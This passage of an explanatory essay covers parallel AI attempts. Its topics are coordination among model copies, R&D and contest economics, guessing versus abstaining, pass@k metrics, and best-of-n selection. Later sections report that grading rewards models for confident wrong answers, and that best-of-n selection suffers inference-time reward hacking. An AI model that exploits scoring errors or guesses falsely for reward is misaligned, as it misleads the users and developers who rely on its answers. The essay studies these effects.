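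*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to shared policies that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to them raises the payoff. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all players could raise the common payoff by moving a tiny amount of probability to that action, because exactly one of them switching would be far more likely than several switching. The original policy would therefore not have been locally optimal.

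In the module example, if both attempts always pick A, switching one of them to B would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. If both instead pick B with probability 0.01, exactly one of them does so 1.98% of the time, and both do so 0.01% of the time. The success rate rises from 60% to 60.8%, so always picking A was not a local optimum.

Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical self-driving taxis that can't coordinate and must serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. Each taxi should toss a fair coin to choose a group. They apply the theorem to programs that share source code or learned parameters. If training has brought a shared policy to a local optimum, retraining only one of the copies can't improve the team's result. But the proof requires that training can move a small amount of probability to any single action, whereas a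 language model's parameters affect its choices on many prompts at once.

Not every equilibrium is a good policy. In another version of the taxi example, both groups are so large that each needs both taxis. Tossing a fair coin is still an equilibrium, but it is worse than any nearby shared policy, because the taxis do better if both become more likely to make the same trip. Copies that only check whether they would gain by deviating alone could keep tossing the coin, while a developer who compares whole policies would choose a better one.

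Even the best shared policy may be easy to improve if two copies can change in different directions. In the module example, if one attempt picks A with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, the success rate rises from 76% to 77%. Moving further in these directions eventually puts one attempt on each module, which guarantees success. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate games, this kind of improvement exists exactly when the best shared policy involves randomness. In their simulations of games with random payoffs, the best shared policy involved randomness in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions.

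### What coordination adds

The simplest way to let copies behave differently is to number them. The developer can give both attempts the instruction "attempt 1 inspects A, attempt 2 inspects B" and tell each one its number. Both still share one policy, but each has information the other lacks, so the pair finds the bug every time.

How much numbering helps depends on how many attempts there are for each possibility. Suppose the bug is equally likely to be in any of ten modules. Two attempts that choose at random find it 19% of the time, compared with 20% if they inspect different modules. Ten attempts find it 65% of the time if they choose at random, and every time if each inspects a different module. Coordination helps little when there are few attempts and many options, because the attempts rarely choose the same option anyway.

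If the searchers can continue until one of them succeeds, they take longer without coordination. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, study searchers who open boxes one by one to find a treasure. If all boxes are equally likely to hold it, each searcher should choose at random among the boxes it hasn't opened yet, and the search takes about twice as long as a coordinated one. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015) shows that when an adversary hides the treasure in an ordered list of boxes, the slowdown approaches a factor of four as the number of searchers grows.

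That paper also gives a reason to accept duplicated work. If two searchers divide the boxes between them and one crashes, nobody opens its share. Searchers that don't rely on each other will still find the treasure if one crashes. A developer whose coding agents often crash or run out of time might therefore assign each part of the program to several attempts.

### Which attempt is this one?

Theories of *self-location* are about what a decision maker should believe when they can't tell which of several occasions they are in. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein consider two rules. Suppose someone faces a question once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember the first time when facing it again. One rule sets the probability of heads at 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of all occasions follow heads. The other keeps the probability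 of heads at 1/2 and splits the remaining half between the two occasions after tails.

Someone who uses the splitting rule will accept a bet that pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. If the bet comes with every question, she gains $1.10 after heads but loses $2 for two questions after tails, an average loss of 45 cents. The counting rule avoids this loss, but it oddly lowers her probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 just because somebody asks the question. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that absentmindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

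The two rules agree when the number of attempts is fixed. If two attempts run wherever the bug is, both rules give a probability of 0.6 that the bug is in module A, and it doesn't matter which of the two attempts is choosing.

The rules differ if the number of attempts varies without the model's knowledge. Suppose the developer runs one attempt on half of her bugs and two on the other half, with the same module probabilities as before. An attempt that counts occasions believes with probability 2/3 that it has a copy, and one that uses the splitting rule believes this with probability 1/2. Its choice also depends on whether it takes itself to decide for this attempt alone or for every attempt in the batch. The table gives the probability of picking A at which an attempt has no reason to change, in each of the four cases:

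| Belief rule | Decides for this attempt alone | Decides for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occasions | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Splitting | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A developer who sets the policy in advance would choose 0.70, which finds the bug 64.5% of the time on average. She needs no theory of self-location, because she can calculate the best policy directly from how often she runs one attempt and how often she runs two. Two of the four combinations also give 0.70. This fits *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which describes two equilibrium concepts that differ under absentmindedness, though the best advance plan satisfies both. Each concept combines a rule for beliefs with an account of how a choice made now relates to choices on other occasions. The other two combinations lower the success rate by less than one percentage point here.

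## What did economists learn from parallel research projects and winner-take-all contests?

In the 1950s, economists advising the US Air Force studied how many aircraft or radar projects to pay for when only the best one would be used. Each project cost millions of dollars, so the sponsor had to decide whether one more was worth its price. Pass@k never falls as k rises, so it doesn't measure whether another attempt is worth paying for.

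### Paying for several prototypes

Nelson (1959) wrote *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. The memorandum argues that parallel development is most clearly worthwhile when the sponsor wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which of several designs is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

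In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. A sponsor wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4, the test shows that the design is good, and it then needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, but it can still be made to work for $100 million and 50 months. The sponsor builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then drops all but one.

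With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million. A second adds $10 million, but there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance that the first is poor and the second is good, which saves $50 million. The average saving is $12 million, so building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. A third also costs $10 million but saves only $7.2 million on average, because it helps only if the first two are both poor. It is worth building only if the sponsor also values the time it saves.

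The savings depend entirely on what the sponsor learns from the prototypes. If the tests revealed nothing, a second prototype would raise the expected cost to $100 million without saving any time. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) makes the same point about development in general. A sponsor should keep several options open if its estimates improve early and cheaply, but should choose the project with the best initial estimate if they improve only once it has spent the whole budget.

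Klein, also at RAND, had evidence that the initial estimates were poor. Of 24 weapon projects, only three ended with the engine their designers had first chosen. In ten of a dozen radar programmes, spending after the first full-scale test was several times the spending before it, so most of the money was still unspent when the test results arrived, as Nelson's argument requires. But every programme also ran into costly unexpected problems, so the sponsor learned less from a test than in the fighter example.

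### Parallel projects or one after another

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared only different numbers of prototypes built at the same time. A sponsor could instead build one and start a second only if the first proved poor. The last row of this table describes a sponsor who builds up to three prototypes in this way and develops the third even if it is poor.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
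|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Building prototypes one at a time costs the least, because the sponsor never pays for one it turns out not to need, but it is also the slowest plan. At Nelson's figure of $1 million per month of delay, building three at once is the best choice in the table.

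Scherer preferred to treat delay as the loss of benefits the project would have brought if finished sooner. In his main calculation, each trial costs $1,000 and succeeds with probability 0.01, and a single success yields yearly benefits until year 25, discounted at 6%. With benefits of $25,000 a year, a sponsor who must run all trials in the first year should run 108, for a 66% chance of success.

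As with the prototypes, an extra trial helps only if it succeeds and the others fail, so the nth trial is worth its cost if

p(1 − p)^(n − 1) × benefit ≥ cost per trial.

The benefits are worth about $296,000 at the start, and the condition holds up to n = 108.

If the sponsor can spread the trials over two years and stop after a success, it should plan for up to 174 trials, and its chance of success rises to 83%. The expected development time increases from 1 year to 1.42 years. Scherer found that two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, while a third and fourth added little. In an earlier calculation, he had found that each round should be larger than the last. For a 95% chance of success over six periods, with each trial succeeding 5% of the time, the cheapest schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 trials. With the largest rounds last, the sponsor is more likely to succeed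 before it has to pay for them.

Scherer concluded that a sponsor should fund more approaches when success is more valuable or when each approach is less likely to succeed. The second part of this rule fails when success is very unlikely. With the same benefit and cost, the condition above gives 19 trials at a success probability of 20%, 53 at 5% and 108 at 1%, but only 79 at 0.5%. Below about 0.34%, even a single trial costs more than its expected benefit.

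These calculations treat all successes as equally good, but profits from real inventions are very uneven. Scherer cites findings that the top tenth of innovations earn between 48% and 93% of all profits in a sample. He simulated this with a dartboard of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. When each throw cost $6,000, the best number of throws was 50, although a player with perfect aim would have needed only 22 to hit every payoff worth more than $6,000. The experiment differs from best-of-n in that the player keeps every different payoff a dart hits. It still shows how repetition wastes attempts, since a second hit on the same payoff earns nothing and about 36 of 100 throws were duplicates. Scherer warns that there would be more duplicates if one organisation ran all the projects and favoured certain technical approaches.

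### When to try the riskier option first

A sponsor who tries options in turn must also choose their order. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved this problem for options with independent rewards, where the searcher pays to learn each reward and keeps only the best one found.

In his example, a company can develop two technologies that make the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. If the company could develop only one, it should choose alpha, which has an expected net value of 62.5, compared with 28 for omega. (These figures leave out the interest rate and development times in Weitzman's version.)

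If it can develop both, it should start with omega. After a success worth 240, it can stop and save alpha's cost of 15. If it starts with alpha, omega is still worth trying even after alpha's better result of 100, so it always pays for both. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha, because it gives a 20% chance of saving 15. With interest and delays included, Weitzman still finds that omega should come first, with an average value of 56.3 compared with 55.9.

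His general rule gives each option a *reservation price* z, the reward already in hand at which the searcher would be indifferent about trying that option. Without discounting, z solves

cost = average of max(reward − z, 0).

For alpha, 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15 gives z = 70. For omega, 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20 gives z = 140. The searcher next tries the untried option with the highest z, and stops once the best reward found exceeds the z of every untried option. Only rewards above z affect the calculation, so reducing alpha's lower reward from 55 to 10 would not change its place in the order.

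Risk is attractive here because a lucky early result saves the cost of further search. A sponsor who develops both technologies at once pays for both, and gets the same 75 as one who starts with alpha. Risk also loses its advantage when every success is worth the same amount, as with a patch that passes all its tests. Weitzman shows that the searcher should then start with the option with the highest probability of success per dollar.

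Weitzman acknowledged that the rule is fragile. It doesn't cover parallel search, or correlated rewards, where trying one option also reveals something about others. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) shows that both the search order and the stopping point can change if the searcher is allowed to take an option without inspecting it first, as a developer does when accepting a patch without running the tests.

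### Rivals choose differently from a planner

So far, a single sponsor has paid for every project and received the benefit. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied what happens when rivals run the projects. In their main model, two firms each choose a research project. Society uses only the better result, and the firm that produced it receives the full value of that result while the other gets nothing. Which firm succeeds therefore matters to the firms but not to society. Dasgupta and Maskin compare the firms' choices with those of a planner who maximises the value of the better result minus the cost of both projects.

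Economists find that rivals' projects are too similar. Suppose two companies are looking for a bug that is in module A with probability 0.7 and otherwise in module B. Each can inspect one module, and they split the prize if both find the bug. If one company inspects A, the other can expect 35% of the prize on average from inspecting A too, but only 30% from inspecting B. Both therefore choose A and find the bug 70% of the time. A planner would send one company to each module and always find it. Even two copies of an AI that each independently chose A with probability 0.7 would find it 79% of the time.

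If a company moved to B, somebody would be more likely to succeed when its rival fails, but the company would receive too little of that benefit to make the move worthwhile. Dasgupta and Maskin prove this for firms that choose symmetrically, under particular assumptions about how similarity affects correlation. They call their conclusion about real research tentative.

On risk, their result is more conditional. A planner who keeps only the better result already likes variance, so the question is whether rivals like it even more. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, one firm's result is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5. The other firm can choose a project with the same range, or one between 3 and 6 with the same average. Working out the payoffs gives:

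| Second firm's project | Average better result | First firm's expected prize | Second firm's expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 5 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 4.89 | 2.28 | 2.61 |

The wider range raises the average of the better result by 0.22 and the second firm's expected prize by 0.28. The extra 0.06 comes from the first firm, which now loses some contests that its high score would have won. If the riskier project costs 0.25 more, the second firm will choose it even though a planner would not.

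Dasgupta and Maskin's proof that rivals take too much risk assumes that the probability of a result doesn't fall too quickly as quality rises. If f(x) is the density of results at quality x, the condition is 1 + x·f′(x)/f(x) > 0. The uniform distributions in the example satisfy it. A normal distribution violates it at high enough values, which for the bold essays, with a mean of 60, are those above about 63.5. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether rivals take more risk than a planner would want when scores are bell-shaped.

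The firms also spend too much on raising their expected quality, since part of what each gains by winning is a prize its rival would otherwise have received. The firms' similar projects and high spending suggest that competition produces too little variety and too much research. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether the total is too high or too low.

### Why prizes for rank reward risk

Many contests award prizes by rank alone, so winning by one point earns as much as winning by fifty. Suppose ten writers compete for one prize, and each writer's marks have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. Each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them raises her standard deviation to 15 without changing her mean, her chance rises to about 31%. A very bad essay leaves her no worse off than a near miss, because last place pays the same as second.

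In a contest between only two equal contestants, more spread in their scores leaves each one's chance of winning at 50%, but if one is weaker, more spread improves that contestant's chance. For example, a writer with a mean score of 60 beats a rival with a mean of 70 only 8% of the time if both have a standard deviation of 5, and 26% of the time if she raises hers to 15.

Risk also weakens the incentive to work hard. When two equally good writers compete and the quality of each one's work has a standard deviation of 5, raising mean quality by one point increases a writer's chance of winning by 5.6 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 15, the increase is only 1.9 points. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) analyses contests in which each person chooses both effort and risk, and finds that the only equilibrium has excessive risk and low effort. Hvide proposes giving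 the highest prize to the most moderate result, which can sustain high effort and low risk. That might suit an employer who needs every employee's output, but it would deny the top prize to the exceptional result a sponsor wants.

Much of the field evidence comes from investment funds. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new money flows disproportionately to the funds with the highest rank within a calendar year, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to gamble. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds losing at mid-year then increased their volatility more than funds that were winning.

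Later studies disagreed, and *Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2012) identified a statistical reason. Sorting funds by their first-half returns also sorts them by the risk they took. Unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal, which can look like managers responding to their rank. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that losing managers increased their risk.

However, the effect can be small. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024) used confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. It found that second-half volatility was 0.2% higher for a hedge fund at the bottom of the mid-year ranking than for one at the top. The average standard deviation of monthly returns was 4%, so if the 0.2% means percentage points, as seems likely, the difference is about a twentieth of the usual level. The best performers also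 raised their risk relative to their peers, which we wouldn't expect if funds gambled only to catch up.

Fund managers differ in many ways besides rank, so experiments help isolate its effect. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were behind took more risk both when they competed for a prize and when they only saw a ranking. Students who were behind took more risk only when they competed for a prize.

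*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) comes closer to the developer's problem because it measures the best result. It analyses 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where software developers compete to write algorithms. The contests covered 645 problems, and groups of different sizes worked on the same problem, so their results could be compared directly. With more competitors, scores fell throughout the distribution, as one would expect if people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The top score fell less than the rest, because each additional person was another chance of an exceptional solution. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where the best approach was uncertain, this extra chance outweighed the lower scores and more competitors improved the winning solution, whereas on more routine problems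 they made it worse.

### What carries over to copies of one model

Parallel attempts resemble a sponsor's projects in some respects and a contest in others.

| | One sponsor's projects | Rivals | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The sponsor's best result | Each wants its own to win | The developer's best result |
| Choice of method | The sponsor can assign different ones | Each chooses separately | One shared policy, with differences from chance or from numbered instructions |
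| Who pays for failures | The sponsor | Each rival | The developer |

If the copies share the developer's goal, they don't have the reasons rivals have to take more risk than a planner would want. One attempt gains nothing by taking a win from another. It also can't respond to being behind by gambling, unless the developer shows it the others' scores. In TopCoder's contests, adding competitors weakened effort but gave more chances of an exceptional solution. Only the second effect has a clear counterpart when a developer starts more copies. The developer could bring back the rivals' motives, though, by rewarding each attempt only when it beats the others.

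As the taxi example showed, a common goal doesn't guarantee a good set of attempts. Dasgupta and Maskin note that efficiency generally also requires a mathematical condition on how the common payoff responds to everybody's choices. Rivals crowd into module A because each of them gains by doing so, and a different prize can separate them. Copies can also crowd into it, but they do so because their shared policy sends them all there.

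Nelson and Scherer's comparison of costs applies almost unchanged to AI attempts, though the sums are smaller. Suppose a working patch is worth $50 to the developer, each attempt costs $2, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.2. Under the condition for one more trial, she should run eight attempts in parallel, which gives an 83% chance of at least one success and an average net gain of $25.60. If she instead runs one at a time and stops at the first success, she needs five attempts on average and nets $40. Parallel attempts are worth the extra money only if she needs the patch soon, or if later attempts could improve on a patch that already works.

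## When is guessing better than abstaining?

An attempt that hasn't found a convincing answer can submit its best guess or abstain by replying "I don't know". The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether a verifier would catch it before anyone relies on it.

### The threshold for a single answer

Suppose a user asks a model one question and acts on whatever it answers. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs λ, and an abstention is worth 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero exactly when

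p > λ/(1 + λ).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, λ is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. If wrong answers do no harm, the threshold is zero and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

### A perfect verifier removes the reason to abstain

Now suppose a developer runs several attempts and a perfect verifier checks them all. The verifier rejects every wrong answer, so nobody pays λ. Like any extra attempt, a guess helps only when all the others fail, so if the attempts are independent, it adds

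p × (chance that all others fail)

to the chance of success. This can be tiny but never negative, so abstaining never beats guessing.

Suppose four attempts each have a 20% chance of fixing a bug, and a fifth has only a guess that works 5% of the time. The guess adds 0.05 × 0.8^4, or about 2 percentage points, to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a working patch is worth $50, the guess is worth about $1. That wouldn't justify starting another attempt for $2, but an attempt that is already running should submit its guess.

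The argument for guessing assumes that checking an answer takes no time. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that checking can take milliseconds for a trivia question but hours for a formal proof. If a person has to review every code patch, a guess with a 5% chance of working may not be worth the reviewer's time.

### When the verifier accepts some wrong answers

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability ε, and each accepted wrong answer costs c. If it has rejected all the other attempts, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)εc on average, so the break-even point is

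p = εc/(1 + εc).

This is the single-answer rule with a penalty of εc, because the verifier lets through only a fraction ε of the wrong answers. With ε = 0.05 and c = 10, an attempt should guess if its answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Without a verifier, the threshold would be 91%.

Here, p is the chance that the guess is right *given that the other attempts failed*, which can be much lower than an attempt's usual success rate. In the earlier example of a possibly misleading bug report, an attempt had a 40% chance of success if the report pointed to the right file and no chance otherwise, for an average of 20%. If the verifier has rejected four attempts, the report probably points to the wrong file, and a fifth attempt has only a 4.6% chance of success.

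With ε = 0.05 and c = 2, the break-even point is 9.1%, so a lone attempt should submit its patch, but a fifth attempt after four rejections should abstain. Each additional guess raises the chance that a wrong patch passes the tests. That patch might also replace a correct one that another attempt has already produced.

### How pass@k rewards random guessing

Pass@k does not penalize wrong attempts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75^16 ≈ 99%.

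*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) objects to using pass@k with a large k to measure how many problems a model can solve by reasoning. In one test, a model attempted probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and its pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem. Guessing uniformly among 30 values would reach 97% with just 100 attempts.

The objection is weaker when there are many possible answers. Random guessing almost never produces a valid formal proof, so a proof that passes the checker on the hundredth attempt is still a real result.

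Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ on each attempt. The next table shows it for three imaginary models. The second and third come from their paper.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Solves every task half of the time | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
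| Always solves half of the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third model could be one that abstains unless it is certain. It has by far the lowest pass@16, but it is the only one that solves any task reliably. The table also shows that τ has to be higher than the success rate of random guessing, since the guesser gets a perfect score at τ = 0.2.

A task with success rate p counts towards Cover@τ for every τ up to p. Averaging Cover@τ over all values of τ with equal weight therefore gives pass@1. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is also an average of Cover@τ, with weights that depend on k:

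pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The formula holds because the weights between 0 and p add up to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the task's pass@k. When k is above 1, the weight is greatest at τ = 0 and falls as τ rises. With k = 16, 81% of the weight is below τ = 0.1 and less than 0.002% is above τ = 0.5. Pass@16 therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks the model solves occasionally.

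Rankings of real models can also change with the measure. Dragoi and colleagues trained a language model with several reinforcement learning methods and tested the resulting models on integration problems. GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, came first on pass@1 with 59.7% and on Cover@0.2 with 66.0%. On Cover@0.8 it came third with 48.7%, behind KL-Cov (56.3%), which is designed to keep the model's outputs varied, and the older method PPO (55.7%). On a second set of tasks, however, KL-Cov came first on all three measures.

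Cover@τ is also directly linked to abstention. If a model knows its success rate on each task but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, Cover@0.9 is the share of tasks it should answer when λ = 9. A developer with a reliable test suite needs this measure less, because the tests will identify the occasional correct answer.

### Ordinary grading also rewards guessing

Guessing can raise a model's score even when it has only one attempt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model's best guess then has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however unsure the model is. This is the single-answer rule with λ = 0.

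Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, which rewards guessing. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a software patch has to pass unit tests. Rewarding guesses seems less worrying there, because a developer with similar tests can discard a failed patch. It is more serious for factual questions, because users often have no way to check the answer.

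Like pass@1, pass@k gives no credit for abstaining, but it increases the reward for unlikely guesses. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 points under pass@1. Sixteen independent guesses of this kind together earn an average of 0.15 points under pass@16.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

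Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They also tested a way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it finds its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered accuracy as well as errors, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

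Without the method, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model's average score was negative, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Do models respond to stated penalties?

Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than the four in the *Nature* study. Their prompts allowed "I don't know", stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and told the model to maximise its expected score. A control version stated no penalty.

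On school mathematics, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained, although each got between 6% and 36% of its answers wrong. With a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 6% wrong averages 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question, so even the most accurate model should have abstained on some questions.

Some models did abstain more on graduate-level science questions when wrong answers carried a stated penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. At that penalty, however, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, and GPT-4o still answered 79% of the questions.

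A model may try to answer an unanswerable question even when it has relevant information internally. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten smaller models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models' internal preference for answering over abstaining distinguished the two kinds of question better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones.

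### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training. Their method, *reinforced hesitation*, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in which a wrong answer scores −λ instead of 0, while "I don't know" still scores 0. They trained a separate copy of a small model for each value of λ and tested the copies on difficult competition mathematics:

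| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was much less efficient, because it reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but correct ones by 19. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made another small model abstain from every question.

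A developer might want one model that abstains when a user will act on its only answer and guesses when a verifier will check many attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty λ and stating it in the prompt, but separate copies were more reliable in their experiments. The single model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate copies.

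A developer can also use abstentions as a signal to try again. Mohamadi and colleagues reran the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 until it gave an answer. With a limit of 64 attempts, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remaining share, mostly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. The retries added 15 percentage points of correct answers and about 4 of wrong ones, so they are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

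In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0.3, which implies a 65% confidence threshold for answering, one model's wrong answers to medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. A smaller model abstained from every question at the same reward. On open-ended mathematics, the smaller model had almost never replied "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward and failed to teach it to abstain. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are uncertain.

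The model can also guess and leave the decision to abstain to a selector. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a learned selector that decides which answers to keep. On a set of trivia questions, the selector kept more answers than a filter based on the model's calibrated confidence, and a smaller share of the answers it kept were wrong. The study did not establish that abstention stays reliable on other datasets.

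No one seems to have directly tested whether training for pass@k makes a model abstain less. It plausibly could, because pass@k gives no credit for abstaining and, as Barakat and colleagues show, training for it puts more weight on tasks the model rarely solves. Those are the tasks where a lone attempt should most often abstain. Researchers could train one copy of a model for pass@1 and another for pass@k, then compare how often each abstains at the same stated penalty.

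## What changes when the selector makes mistakes?

Best-of-n returns the attempt with the highest score, which isn't always the best attempt. A high score can come from good work or from a scoring error in the attempt's favour, and the selector can't distinguish the two.

Suppose two essays both deserve 70 points, and a reward model gives each either 60 or 80 with equal probability. At least one essay gets 80 three quarters of the time, so the winner's average score is 75. The reward model is right on average for each essay, but it overrates the winner by an average of five points. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

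The overestimate grows with the number of attempts. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation q, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(q² + e²), and on average only a fraction q²/(q² + e²) of the winner's lead over the mean is real. Therefore

expected true quality of the winner = μ + m(n)·q²/√(q² + e²),

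where m(n) is again the expected highest of n standard normal draws. With μ = 70, q = 3 and e = 4, the best-scored of ten essays has an average score of 77.7 but an average true quality of 72.8. A perfect selector would reach 74.6.

The selector's errors matter only when they differ between attempts, since adding ten points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In this model, extra attempts still improve the result, though by less than the rise in the top score. Extra attempts can make the result worse if the very highest scores tend to go to bad attempts.

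### The best correct attempt against the best wrong one

Yano and colleagues explain how this happens on tasks with right and wrong answers. If each attempt is correct with probability p, a batch of n contains about np correct attempts and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the top-scoring correct attempt outscores the top-scoring wrong one. As n grows, both top scores move into the upper tails of their distributions, and the group with the longer tail eventually has the higher top score.

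Suppose the scores in each group are normal, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and wrong attempts. If wrong attempts have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, their highest score eventually catches up. With √(2 ln n) as an approximation for m(n), setting μc + σc√(2 ln n) equal to μw + σw√(2 ln n) gives the same crossing estimate as for the two essay methods:

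n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the approximate scale of the turnover, not the exact best number of attempts. The next table gives directly calculated accuracy for one such case, with μc = 1, σc = 0.5, μw = 0, σw = 1 and half of all attempts correct.

| Attempts | Reward model selects | Perfect verifier selects |
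|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 75% |
| 5 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 71% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 9% | Almost 100% |

Accuracy peaks at five attempts. A batch of 100 contains about 50 correct answers, but the developer would do better to make a single attempt and accept the result than to select from that batch.

Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns. A second attempt helps exactly when a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one more than half of the time, which for normal scores means that correct attempts have the higher mean. The upper tails determine what happens in the long run:

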